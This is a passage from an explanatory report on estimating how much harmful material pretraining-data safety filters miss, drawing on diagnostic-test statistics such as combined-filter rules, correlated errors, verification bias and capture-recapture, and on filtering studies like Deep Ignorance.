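The five classifiers improved because they had learned what this collection looked like and what its labellers counted as harmful. The share of harmful pairs was the same before and after, so rarity can't explain the improvement. A stricter threshold can't explain it either, because sensitivity also rose for all five. More than a third of the pairs they flagged were still harmless.

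Some classifiers score well on tests because their training data included test examples. *GuardNet* (2026) describes a detector with 184 million parameters that had a perfect F1 score on a test overlapping with public data but scored 0 on 200 unseen examples, which means it caught none of the harmful ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which covers ten guard models from seven organisations, reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts and suggests that public test questions may have leaked into training data. This problem is different from a spectrum effect, but it also misleads a developer who trusts the published score.

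Language is another source of unfamiliar text. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test of guard models in African languages, every family of models scored highest in English. The best English F1 score was 98.56 out of 100, but the paper warns that such scores do not carry over to languages with little training data. *CREST* (2025) proposes sorting 100 languages into groups of similar ones, translating the training examples into 13 widely used languages drawn from those groups, and relying on the classifier to handle the rest. Translation would help a classifier recognise familiar kinds of harm in new languages, but it would not supply examples of harmful material that only speakers of those languages write.

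*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compares seven filtering methods on samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and finds that they remove very different types of harmful content. A filter with high overall sensitivity can therefore still miss most of the harmful content in one category.

The same goes for specificity. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model whose harmless training examples fall into two groups: requests that resemble a particular kind of harmful request but have a different intent, and everyday requests on subjects such as cooking, law or programming. Each group is meant to correct a different kind of false positive. If developers of safety filters reported specificity separately for harmless documents that resemble harmful ones and for everyday documents, others could estimate how much harmless text the filter would remove from a corpus with a different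 mix of the two.

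## What changes when filters are combined?

A developer who runs two filters can remove every document that either filter flags, or only those that both flag. Requiring both flags keeps more harmless text but also lets more target material through.

Epidemiologists often call the both-flags rule serial testing and the either-flag rule parallel testing. The names are confusing, because a clinic can apply either rule with tests run one after the other or at the same time. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) shows that the order does not change the combined error rates. It only affects how many tests the clinic has to run.

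### The two rules when errors are independent

Suppose the two filters make their mistakes independently, so that target documents missed by one filter are no more likely than others to escape the other filter. Suppose the same is true of mistakes about harmless documents. With sensitivities *Se*₁ and *Se*₂ and specificities *Sp*₁ and *Sp*₂, the both-flags rule has:

sensitivity = *Se*₁ × *Se*₂

specificity = 1 − (1 − *Sp*₁)(1 − *Sp*₂)

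The either-flag rule has:

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − *Se*₁)(1 − *Se*₂)

specificity = *Sp*₁ × *Sp*₂

The table applies these formulas to a corpus of 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 are target material. Filter A has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 92.5%, close to the estimates for the *Deep Ignorance* word list. Filter B has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%.

| | A alone | B alone | Both-flags rule | Either-flag rule |
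|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | 98% | 95% | 93.1% | 99.9% |
| Specificity | 92.5% | 95% | 99.6% | 87.9% |
| Target documents missed | 20 | 50 | 69 | 1 |
| Harmless documents removed | 7,425 | 4,950 | 371 | 12,004 |
| Precision | 12% | 16% | 71% | 8% |
| Residual contamination | 0.022% | 0.053% | 0.070% | 0.001% |

Removing only the data that both filters flag raises precision from 12% to 71% compared with using filter A alone, but it triples residual contamination. Removing everything that either filter flags cuts contamination to about 0.001%, but the developer loses 13% of the corpus, nearly all of it harmless.

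Using a second filter to review flagged documents, and removing only those that both filters flag, keeps more harmless text but misses more harmful documents than using either filter alone.

Removing only the documents that both filters flag also takes much less computation. If filter A runs first, filter B has to read only the 8,405 documents that A flagged. Under the either-flag rule, B has to read the other 91,595, about eleven times as many. If A is a word list and B is a language model, a developer short of computing power has a reason to choose the both-flag rule, even though it leaves more harmful text in the data.

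Some researchers skip the second stage to keep sensitivity high. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested how text about AI affects a model's behaviour. It used only a word list to remove such text, and the list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. The paper prioritises catching this text over precision, and suggests that later work could add more stages so that fewer harmless documents are removed.

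With three filters, a developer can remove whatever at least two of them flag. This majority rule can improve sensitivity and specificity at once. By Böttcher and colleagues' formulas, three independent filters, each with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, would together reach 97.2% on both measures. The developer has to pay for the extra filters, and the gain depends on the filters' errors being independent.

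### When filters make the same mistakes

Two filters are conditionally dependent if they make mistakes on the same items more often, or less often, than chance would predict. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a bacterial disease in sheep, gives formulas that allow for this by adding a covariance to each product. For target material, the covariance *c* is the share of target documents that both filters flag, minus *Se*₁ × *Se*₂. For harmless documents, the covariance *h* is the share that both filters leave alone, minus *Sp*₁ × *Sp*₂. The both-flags rule then has:

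sensitivity = *Se*₁ × *Se*₂ + *c*

specificity = 1 − [(1 − *Sp*₁)(1 − *Sp*₂) + *h*]

The either-flag rule has:

sensitivity = 1 − [(1 − *Se*₁)(1 − *Se*₂) + *c*]

specificity = *Sp*₁ × *Sp*₂ + *h*

If the filters tend to miss the same target documents, *c* is positive. This lowers the sensitivity of the either-flag rule and raises that of the both-flags rule.

In the example, filter A misses 20 target documents and filter B misses 50. The overlap is greatest when B also misses all 20 documents that A misses. The either-flag rule then lets through 20 target documents instead of 1, and residual contamination rises to about 0.023%, slightly higher than with A alone because the developer has also removed the harmless documents that only B flagged.

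A much smaller overlap in misses still makes the combined filters less effective. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 target documents are so blatant that both filters always catch them. All the misses fall among the other 100, of which A misses 20 and B misses 50. Even if the filters err independently within this group, B misses half of A's 20, so 10 documents escape both filters. The table compares the three cases, assuming that mistakes about harmless documents remain independent.

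| Overlap between misses | Missed under either-flag rule | Residual contamination | Missed under both-flags rule | Residual contamination |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chance only | 1 | 0.001% | 69 | 0.070% |
| Same 100 hard documents | 10 | 0.011% | 60 | 0.061% |
| Complete | 20 | 0.023% | 50 | 0.051% |

Contamination under the either-flag rule varies about twentyfold between the first row and the last, while contamination under the both-flags rule changes by less than a third. A developer who doesn't know how the misses overlap can therefore predict contamination fairly well under the both-flags rule, but hardly at all under the either-flag rule.

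The both-flags rule depends more on how much the filters' mistakes on harmless documents overlap. If filter A flagged every harmless document that filter B flags, the rule would remove 4,950 harmless documents instead of 371, and precision would fall from 71% to about 16%, the same as for B alone.

Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) explain in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* why we should expect some dependence between tests. If two tests measure the same underlying trait, patients close to the threshold are hard cases for both, so the results will be correlated even if the measurement errors are independent. Two filters that both estimate how harmful a text is would have the same problem with borderline documents.

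### How much tests overlap in medicine

Fanshawe and colleagues illustrate the problem with 1,309 patients who took the same test for blood in the stool twice. The first test was positive in 9 of the 10 patients with bowel cancer. The second test missed the same cancer as the first, so counting a positive on either test left sensitivity at 90% and added 48 false positives. If the two results had been independent, sensitivity would have risen to 99%.

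Ten cancers are too few to establish how repeating the test affects sensitivity. The 1,299 patients without cancer provide firmer evidence that the two tests' errors were dependent. If the errors had been independent, the combined specificity would have been 81.1%, but it was 86.4% because many of the same people had false positives both times.

Different tests can also miss the same cases. Böttcher and colleagues analysed nine antibody tests for COVID-19, whose median sensitivities ranged from 55% to 70%. On average, two tests both detected an infection 1.42 times as often as they would have if their results were independent. At that rate, two tests that each detect 60% of infections would both miss 31% of them, compared with 16% under independence.

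Even tests based on different technologies share some misses. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* (Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues, 2010) describes a trial in which mammography and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) both missed 3 of 33 breast cancers, or 9%. In the paper's model of such a trial, mammography misses 31% of cancers and MRI misses 14%. If those misses were independent, both tests would miss about 4% of cancers. However, three cancers is a small number, and the model's error rates come from other studies.

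### Why filters share misses

Filters trained on labels from the same source are likely to miss the same harmful documents. Suppose a large language model labels the training examples for two classifiers and wrongly marks a certain kind of harmful document as harmless. Both classifiers will learn to let such documents through, even if their designs are quite different.

The two stages in *Deep Ignorance* are closely related because O'Brien and colleagues built both from the same papers and the judgements of the same model, Llama 3.3 70B. Llama labelled only web pages that the word list had flagged, so the classifier had no labelled examples of pages the list had missed and might do poorly if a developer used it to find them. This mattered less for O'Brien and colleagues because they removed a page only if both stages flagged it, so their classifier never had to judge a page that the list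 had passed.

Research on other machine learning systems supports the concern about shared training data. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) reports that training models on the same data reliably made them fail the same individuals more often. Models may also fail on the same cases for other reasons. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) notes that some examples, such as noisy recordings and corrupted images, may be hard for any model. Replacing the labeller would not help with such examples.

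Using a second labeller from another company may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that two models often give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This agreement was higher for models that shared a developer or an architecture, but also for more accurate models. Two leading models from different companies may therefore share more errors than two weaker ones.

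*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures probably overstate how similarly the models reason, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misjudgement. Labelling documents is also a different task from predicting events.

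Filters overlap less when they select for different things. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) combined three classifiers that score web pages for quality. Two were trained on scores from different language models, and the third on instruction data and popular forum posts. Each classifier put about 5% of documents in its top group, and the combined top group included every document that any of them had put there. That group would have stayed at about 5% of documents if the classifiers had all chosen the same ones, and reached 14.3% if they had chosen independently. It actually held 12.6% of the tokens, so the classifiers mostly chose different text. The comparison is rough because 12.6% is a share of tokens, while the other figures are shares of documents.

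The choices differed partly because the classifiers used different definitions of quality. Safety filters with different definitions of harm would also flag different documents, but each would add its own false positives. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four pretraining filters on sentences from Common Crawl: a list of slurs, a list of sexual terms and two classifiers for toxic or abusive language. Two annotators reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many cases on which the filters disagreed, so the filters may do better on ordinary text.

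The four filters still missed some content when combined. In a category that covers toxic language, MD-Judge, a guard model, flagged 2,948 sentences that had passed every filter, although three of the filters were meant to catch toxic language. Some of these sentences were probably not harmful, since the annotators would also have kept 91.3% of the content that guard models flagged.

Stranisci and colleagues also measured how often pairs of systems agreed. High agreement doesn't show that two filters share errors, because two accurate filters agree when both are right, which is usually the case. To measure conditional dependence, a developer has to know which documents are target material and compare the filters' outputs separately on target and harmless documents.

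Errors in a single classifier can also weaken two safeguards at once. *DETER* (2026) combines removing medical text from the pretraining data with training the model against medical text. Medical documents that the classifier misses stay in the ordinary training data. If the same classifier also selects the text for the second method, that method will not use those documents either.

### Long documents get more chances to fail

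A single filter becomes a repeated test when it reads a document in pieces. The classifier that O'Brien and colleagues used, which can read up to 8,192 tokens at once, in effect applies the either-flag rule to the chunks of a longer document, since one flagged chunk is enough to remove it. If the classifier wrongly flags a share *q* of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, then for a harmless document with *n* chunks:

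chance of a false positive = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* at 1%, a harmless document has a 1% chance of removal if it has one chunk, 5% if it has five and 18% if it has twenty. Repeated medical screening has the same effect. Ringham and colleagues cite a cumulative false-positive rate of 50% after ten mammograms. If the results were independent, a false-positive rate of 6.7% per mammogram would produce this.

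Chunk size also matters. A 100,000-token book splits into 13 chunks of 8,192 tokens or 196 chunks of 512. At the same error rate per chunk, the chance that the filter wrongly removes the book is 12% with the large chunks and 86% with the small ones. Most web pages fit in one large chunk, so the problem mainly affects books, scientific papers and manuals.

But chunks from the same document are not independent. A harmless virology textbook might trigger the classifier in many places and a cookbook in none. If the false positives are concentrated in a few documents, the filter will remove fewer documents than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where every chunk of a document is classified the same way, the document's length doesn't affect its chance of being removed.

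Extra chunks also give a filter more chances to catch a harmful document, but only if the harmful text is spread throughout. If only one passage in a long manual is dangerous, the filter has one chance to recognize it. A flag on any other chunk would be a false positive that happened to catch a harmful document.

A developer could require at least two flagged chunks before the filter removes a document. Fanshawe and colleagues describe screening programmes that use a similar rule, counting a person as positive after a set number of positive results. For the 13-chunk book, the chance of a false positive would fall from 12% to 0.7%. But the filter would then usually let through a document with a single dangerous passage.

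### One stage or two?

O'Brien and colleagues trained models that allow a comparison between using the word list alone and having the classifier review what the list flagged. They tried each design at both stages of training, pretraining and annealing, which gave four filtered models, and trained a fifth on unfiltered data.

The researchers measured biothreat proxy knowledge with two versions of WMDP-Bio. The multiple-choice version has 868 questions, after they removed 405 that three other models could answer from the options alone. The cloze version has 1,076 questions and doesn't show the model the options. The researchers computed the probability the model gave each of the four answers, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as its choice. Guessing would score 25% on either version, and a lower score means the filtering worked better.

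| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Multiple choice | Cloze | Average proxy knowledge | Average general score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 39.66% | 56.05% |
| List only | List only | 35.37% | 24.44% | 29.90% | 55.53% |
| List only | List and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 30.38% | 57.88% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 30.50% | 57.37% |
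| List and classifier | List only | 36.75% | 25.19% | 30.97% | 56.22% |

The general score is the average score on four tests: MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects; PIQA, which covers everyday physical reasoning; LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage; and HellaSwag, in which it picks the most plausible continuation of a situation.

All four designs reduced proxy knowledge. The filtered models scored an average of 8.7 to 9.8 percentage points below the unfiltered one, and their cloze scores were close to guessing. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that using the list alone at both stages reduced proxy knowledge the most and lowered general knowledge by less than one point.

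The differences between the filtered models are too small to support a ranking. Their average proxy scores are within 1.1 points of each other, while the standard error of a score (the typical error from testing on a limited sample of questions) is about 1.6 points for multiple choice and 1.3 for cloze. The ranking also depends on the test, since the model with the list alone in pretraining and both filters in annealing did best on multiple choice and worst on cloze.

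The general scores are no more decisive. The highest average among the filtered models is 2.35 points above the lowest, but LAMBADA accounts for 1.7 of those points. The paper also reports two LAMBADA scores for what appears to be the same unfiltered model, 47.08% in this comparison and 51.87% elsewhere. Three of the four filtered models have higher averages than the unfiltered one, which is more likely noise than a benefit of removing biology text.

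O'Brien and colleagues report one training run for each design, so the results can't show how much the scores would vary between runs of the same design. They also changed more than the number of filters between designs. They filtered one model's pretraining data with the list alone and its annealing data with both filters. To keep the amount of scientific text similar, they replaced the annealing documents they removed with ones that the list had flagged but the classifier had approved.

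Removing only documents that both filters flag should let more target material through, but the classifier's very low threshold may have kept the increase small. The designs differed far more in how much text they removed. In annealing, the list alone removed 9.36% of documents, and adding the classifier cut this to 4.96%.

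## How can anyone find out what a filter missed?

To count the harmful documents a filter missed, a developer has to search the documents it kept, where harmful ones are rare. Reviewers find far more harmful text per hour among the flagged documents, so they tend to do most of their checking there. If the developer then calculates sensitivity from the checked documents alone, the result will usually be too high, because most of the misses are among the documents nobody read. Epidemiologists call this verification bias.

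Partial verification bias also affects software that searches medical records for patients with a particular condition. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) gives the example of reviewers who read every record the software flagged but only a small, nonrandom subset of the others.

### Correcting for unchecked documents

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates verification bias with 500 imaginary people who are scanned for cancer. A biopsy shows who has cancer, but not everyone gets one.

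| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But three quarters of the people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans. Begg and Greenes proposed a correction in 1983 that scales each group's biopsy results up to the full group, as in the last column. With this correction, the scan catches 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%, and its specificity rises from 58% to 91%.

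For a filter that flags *F* documents and keeps *K*, let *a* be the share of target material among the flagged documents that reviewers checked, and *b* the share among the kept documents they checked. Then:

corrected sensitivity = *F* × *a* / (*F* × *a* + *K* × *b*)

The difficulty is estimating *b*. The invented filter from the first section flagged 5,850 documents, of which 900 were target material, and kept 94,150, of which 100 were target material. Suppose reviewers read 585 flagged documents and find 90 targets, then read 942 kept documents and find one. The uncorrected sensitivity is 90 out of 91, or 99%, and the corrected sensitivity is 90%, which is the true value. However, about 37% of samples of 942 kept documents would contain no targets, which would make the corrected sensitivity 100%. A sample with two targets would make it 82%.

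Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in published research. In one study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer, the researchers found no missed cases among the women they checked, so they reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single missed case would have reduced the figure to 70%.

The correction also assumes that the checked items are typical of their group. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, applied it to 2,688 patients who had a heart scan, only 471 of whom also had the definitive examination. The correction lowered the scan's estimated sensitivity from 97.5% to 81.9% (95% confidence interval 68% to 93%). Another method, which allowed for doctors choosing patients for the examination partly based on whether they were really ill, gave an estimate of 71%.

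A developer who mainly cares about residual contamination can avoid some of this difficulty, because *b* is already an estimate of it. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that predictive values remain unbiased if the test result alone determines who is checked. Reviewers can therefore estimate residual contamination from a random sample of kept documents without correcting for verification bias. If they choose documents that look suspicious, the estimate will probably be too high.

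### A test the word list could not fail

O'Brien and colleagues added 7,664 web pages to their first test of the *Deep Ignorance* word list. The pages came from a collection of web documents "escalated by the block list", so the list had already flagged them and could not miss any in the test. Adding them raised the list's sensitivity from 98.02% to 98.21%. Still, O'Brien and colleagues took the two results as a sign that the list was probably catching the vast majority of target documents.

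The published figures confirm this. Of the added pages, 1,027 were target material and 6,637 were harmless. The sensitivity and precision in each test imply that the list flagged 9,588 target documents in the first test and 10,615 in the second, an increase of exactly 1,027. The number of harmless documents it flagged rose by about 6,635, which matches 6,637 allowing for rounding. The result therefore tells us nothing about target material on web pages that the list had passed.

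The table extends the earlier reconstruction to lower sensitivities on web text, again assuming that the list removed 3.9 million target documents. The list left about 375 million documents in the corpus.

| Sensitivity on web text | Target documents missed | Residual contamination | Expected targets in a random sample of 15,000 kept documents |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 98.2% | 72,000 | 0.019% | 3 |
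| 80% | 1.0 million | 0.26% | 39 |
| 50% | 3.9 million | 1.05% | 157 |

With a sensitivity of 50%, the list would have cut contamination by less than half, compared with about fiftyfold in the first row. The last column shows that a fairly small sample could be used to distinguish these cases. O'Brien and colleagues could have found out whether the sensitivity was closer to 98% or 80% by labelling 15,000 kept pages, provided the labels were accurate. That is a fifth of the number of flagged pages they had Llama label.

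### Random samples and the rule of three

If reviewers find *k* target documents in a random sample of *n* kept documents, the estimated residual contamination is *k*/*n*. Multiplying this by the number of kept documents gives the number missed. Finding none does not mean that there are none. If the true contamination is *c*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *c*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *c* is about 3/*n*, which gives the rule of three:

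upper 95% limit on contamination when *k* is zero ≈ 3/*n*

A developer who found no target documents in a sample of 15,000 could conclude that contamination was probably no higher than 0.02%. At that rate, a kept corpus of 375 million documents could still contain 75,000 target documents. For the *Deep Ignorance* list, that limit would mean a sensitivity of at least 98.1% on web text. If the developer had sampled only 1,500 documents and found no targets, the corpus could still contain 750,000.

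*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) applies the rule of three to an AI system that takes food and drink orders. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in the system's conversations, and its automatic check had caught none of them. By the rule, the check could still have a sensitivity of up to 13%. It missed the defects because it responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules.

A precise estimate takes much more work than an upper limit. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of hits, so reviewers need about 100 hits to estimate contamination to within 20%. At a contamination rate of 0.019%, they would have to read more than 500,000 documents to find that many.

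### When a model does the labelling

Few developers would pay experts to read so much text, so the labels are likely to come from a large language model. Its false positives would then be a serious problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. The paper points out that if 0.1% of views are violations and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half of the views it flags are not violations.

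Target material would be even rarer in the kept data if the *Deep Ignorance* list had a sensitivity of 98.2% on the web. A sample of 15,000 documents would then contain about 3 targets, and a labeller with a specificity of 99.9% would wrongly flag about 15 other documents. Counting all 18 as targets would lead to an estimate that the list had missed 450,000 documents, when it had actually missed 72,000.

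The standard correction comes from a paper by Rogan and Gladen, *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). A labeller reports a share of positives made up of the target documents it recognises and the harmless ones it wrongly marks. Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (reported share + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Here *Se* and *Sp* are the labeller's sensitivity and specificity. With 18 hits in 15,000 documents, the reported share is 0.12%. If *Se* is 90% and *Sp* is 99.9%, the corrected share is 0.022%, or about 83,000 missed documents.

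The correction works only if the developer knows the labeller's specificity very accurately. Suppose experts test the labeller on 10,000 documents known to be harmless, and it wrongly marks 10. The true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. At the lower rate, the corrected contamination is 0.08%, or about 290,000 missed documents. At the higher rate, it is negative, which is impossible.

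Having experts reread the 18 hits would take much less work and would remove the false positives. It would not recover target documents that the labeller missed, but with a sensitivity of 90%, those would change the estimate by only about a tenth.

### The correction in recent research

Researchers have recently begun applying the Rogan-Gladen correction to language models that grade other models' answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% overstates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when the true accuracy is above 75%. They give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty about the judge's error rates as well as chance variation in the test. They also recommend using more of the human labels to measure whichever error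 rate adds more uncertainty. When almost all the data is harmless, the false-positive rate adds more, so nearly all of the documents used to check the labeller should be harmless.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of correct answers changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A spectrum effect would break that condition. Error rates measured on pages that a word list flagged, for example, may be wrong for the pages it kept.

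In an example from *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), one judge's sensitivity and specificity on biology questions added up to 1.09 for answers from one model and 1.38 for answers from another. Random guessing would give 1. Applying the judge's error rates from one model's answers to both models can make the better model appear worse, with high apparent confidence. A developer comparing what two filters missed could make the same mistake by checking the labeller on only one filter's output.

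The correction can also become useless for rare targets when it is based on few human labels. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judged which pairs of comments from scientific reviewers were similar. Its specificity was 96.8%, based on 94 human-labelled pairs, and the researchers set the corrected share to zero whenever the model judged fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three human labels for estimating specificity on one dataset, and three of its four corrected rates were negative.

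At the other extreme, the labeller may report nothing at all. Zhang and colleagues note that the correction then fails, because the true rate cannot be recovered from a reported rate of zero.

Some researchers try to estimate a labeller's errors without human labels. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) does this by collecting several judgements of each item and allowing for their tendency to agree. When the strength of that tendency is unknown, the method needs at least five judgements per item.

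### Sampling where misses are likely

A developer can find more target documents for the same effort by sampling documents with high risk scores more often. At Pinterest, a model scores each item for risk, and Dobi and colleagues give items with higher scores, or more views, a better chance of entering the sample. They then weight each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection, which prevents the extra sampling from biasing the result. For a filter, with *y* equal to 1 for target documents and 0 for others, and *p* the chance of drawing a document, the estimate is:

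residual contamination = sum of (*y*/*p*) / sum of (1/*p*)

In three policy areas at Pinterest, using risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times compared with sampling by views alone.

The benefit of sampling by score depends on whether the scores identify the documents the filter missed. Suppose 100,000 target documents remain among 375 million, and a classifier places 80,000 of them in the top 1% of scores. The developer samples 7,500 documents from the top 1% and 7,500 from the rest. The top sample would contain about 160 targets, enough to estimate that group's total to within about 16%. The other sample would probably contain none, in which case, by the rule of three, there could still be up to 150,000 more targets in the rest. The developer would have good evidence that the filter missed tens of thousands of documents, but only a loose upper limit on the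 total.

The labeller's mistakes also matter more in this design. Each hit among the low-scoring documents would represent about 49,500 documents, so one false positive there could increase the estimate by half. Dobi and colleagues measure the labeller's errors on items drawn by the same weighted method. If the estimate changes suddenly, they have experts review the hits that affect it most.

In simulations, Dobi and colleagues found that relying too heavily on the risk score made the estimate worse. Sampling in proportion to the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but sampling in proportion to the score's fourth power produced an interval 2.9 times as wide as the narrowed one.

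### Comparing two filters

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases both missed. According to *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025), ecologists developed it to count wild animals by catching them, releasing them and then catching animals again. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) uses a more elaborate version to estimate deaths in the Gaza conflict.

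Suppose one filter catches *n*₁ target documents, another catches *n*₂, and *m* of these are the same documents. If the filters' misses are independent, the share of the second filter's catches that the first also caught, *m*/*n*₂, is an estimate of the first filter's sensitivity. Dividing *n*₁ by that share gives:

estimated total of target documents = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applies a small-sample version of this formula to a search through 2,000 prediction markets. A keyword search found 49 relevant markets, a search by meaning found 56, and 30 were found by both. Together they found 75 different markets, and the estimated total was 91, which implies that both missed about 16. The paper treats this as a check on the searches rather than a full count, because the estimate is too low when both methods tend to miss the same items.

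The previous section's example shows how serious this undercount can be. Filter A caught 980 of 1,000 target documents and filter B caught 950. When both had trouble with the same 100 hard documents, they had 940 catches and 10 misses in common. Capture-recapture would put the total at 990.4, which is only 1% too low. But the filters together caught 990, so this estimate implies that fewer than one document escaped both, when 10 did. If B had missed all 20 documents that A missed, the estimate would be that none escaped both.

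False positives cause the opposite error. Filters A and B also flagged thousands of harmless documents, with little overlap. If the developer put every flagged document into the formula unchecked, the estimate would be about 38,000 targets instead of 1,000. The developer therefore needs reliable labels for the flagged documents, but not for those that both filters kept. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited* addresses the equivalent problem in medicine, where doctors often confirm the diagnosis only in people with at least one positive test.

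### Labels that share the filter's mistakes

All these methods depend on a reference standard, the labels the developer treats as true. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* (Barton, Ethier and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a test's real sensitivity from the estimate obtained by comparing it with a reference test, which can itself be wrong. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) explains that errors in the reference can make the estimate too high or too low, depending on whether the two tests tend to err on the same patients.

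Labelling errors can make the invented filter's sensitivity, which is actually 90%, appear too high or too low. Suppose a labeller recognises all 900 target documents that the filter caught, but only 20 of the 100 it missed. The filter's sensitivity will appear to be 900 out of 920, or 98%. Now suppose the labeller recognises 90% of the target documents in each group and wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless documents as targets. Most harmless documents are in the kept data, so most of these false positives will look like documents the filter missed, and its sensitivity will appear to be about 82%.

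Shared errors are especially likely when the same model labels the filter's training examples and its test set. Maini and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for both when they built SafeLM, so if GPT-4o-mini consistently overlooked some kind of harm, the test would not record the classifier's failure to catch it as an error.

Reviewers who know the filter's decision may be influenced by it. Pavlou and colleagues describe how doctors may search harder for disease after a positive test. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed human labellers the model's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this would bias their answers towards that verdict. A developer can reduce the problem by mixing flagged and kept documents and hiding the filter's decisions from reviewers.

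Researchers can also overestimate the sensitivity of the second of two tests in a series. Ringham and colleagues modelled a trial in which women have an MRI scan after a mammogram finds no cancer. In their model, MRI catches 86% of all cancers but only 71% of those that mammography misses. The researchers running the trial would learn about only a tenth of the cancers that both tests miss, because the other women with missed cancers never have a biopsy. They would therefore calculate a sensitivity of 96% for MRI. A developer who added a second filter to search the documents the first one kept would make the same error if they counted as misses only the harmful documents that later came to light.

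*Deep Ignorance* reverses the order, so the classifier reviews only the documents that the word list flagged. Testing the classifier on those documents can show how many target documents it wrongly restores to the training data, but not how many the list missed. If the list flagged 80% of the target documents in the corpus and the classifier caught 95% of those, the two stages together would catch 76%.

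## How do missed documents affect what a model knows?

Residual contamination describes the training data, not what a model learns from the missed documents. To find that out, researchers train one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, then compare their knowledge.

### Medicine as a stand-in for weapons

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to know much about weapons, so they removed medical content from the training data instead. They tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. Their definition of medicine included symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology and virology, but excluded public health, psychology and healthcare policy.

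The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. When trained on ordinary web text instead, even a model with 1.8 billion parameters did poorly on medical tests, so a filter would have had little knowledge to remove.

The study compared two kinds of filter. A document filter removes a whole page if a classifier judges it to be medical. A token filter judges each token separately and filters only those judged medical, leaving the rest of the page in place. In the strongest version, called removal, a placeholder replaces each of those tokens, and the model doesn't learn to predict what was there.

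### Compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford measured knowledge mainly by loss, a number that is higher when a model is worse at predicting the next token. Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so they converted them into amounts of computation:

1. Train a model on filtered data and measure its loss on medical papers.
2. Train unfiltered models of several sizes, and plot their loss on the same papers against the computation used to train them.
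3. Use the plot to find how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the filtered model's loss.
4. Divide the computation used for the filtered model by this amount. The result is the compute slowdown.

A slowdown of 10 means that a filtered model predicts medical papers only as well as an unfiltered one trained with a tenth of the computation. For the models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal.

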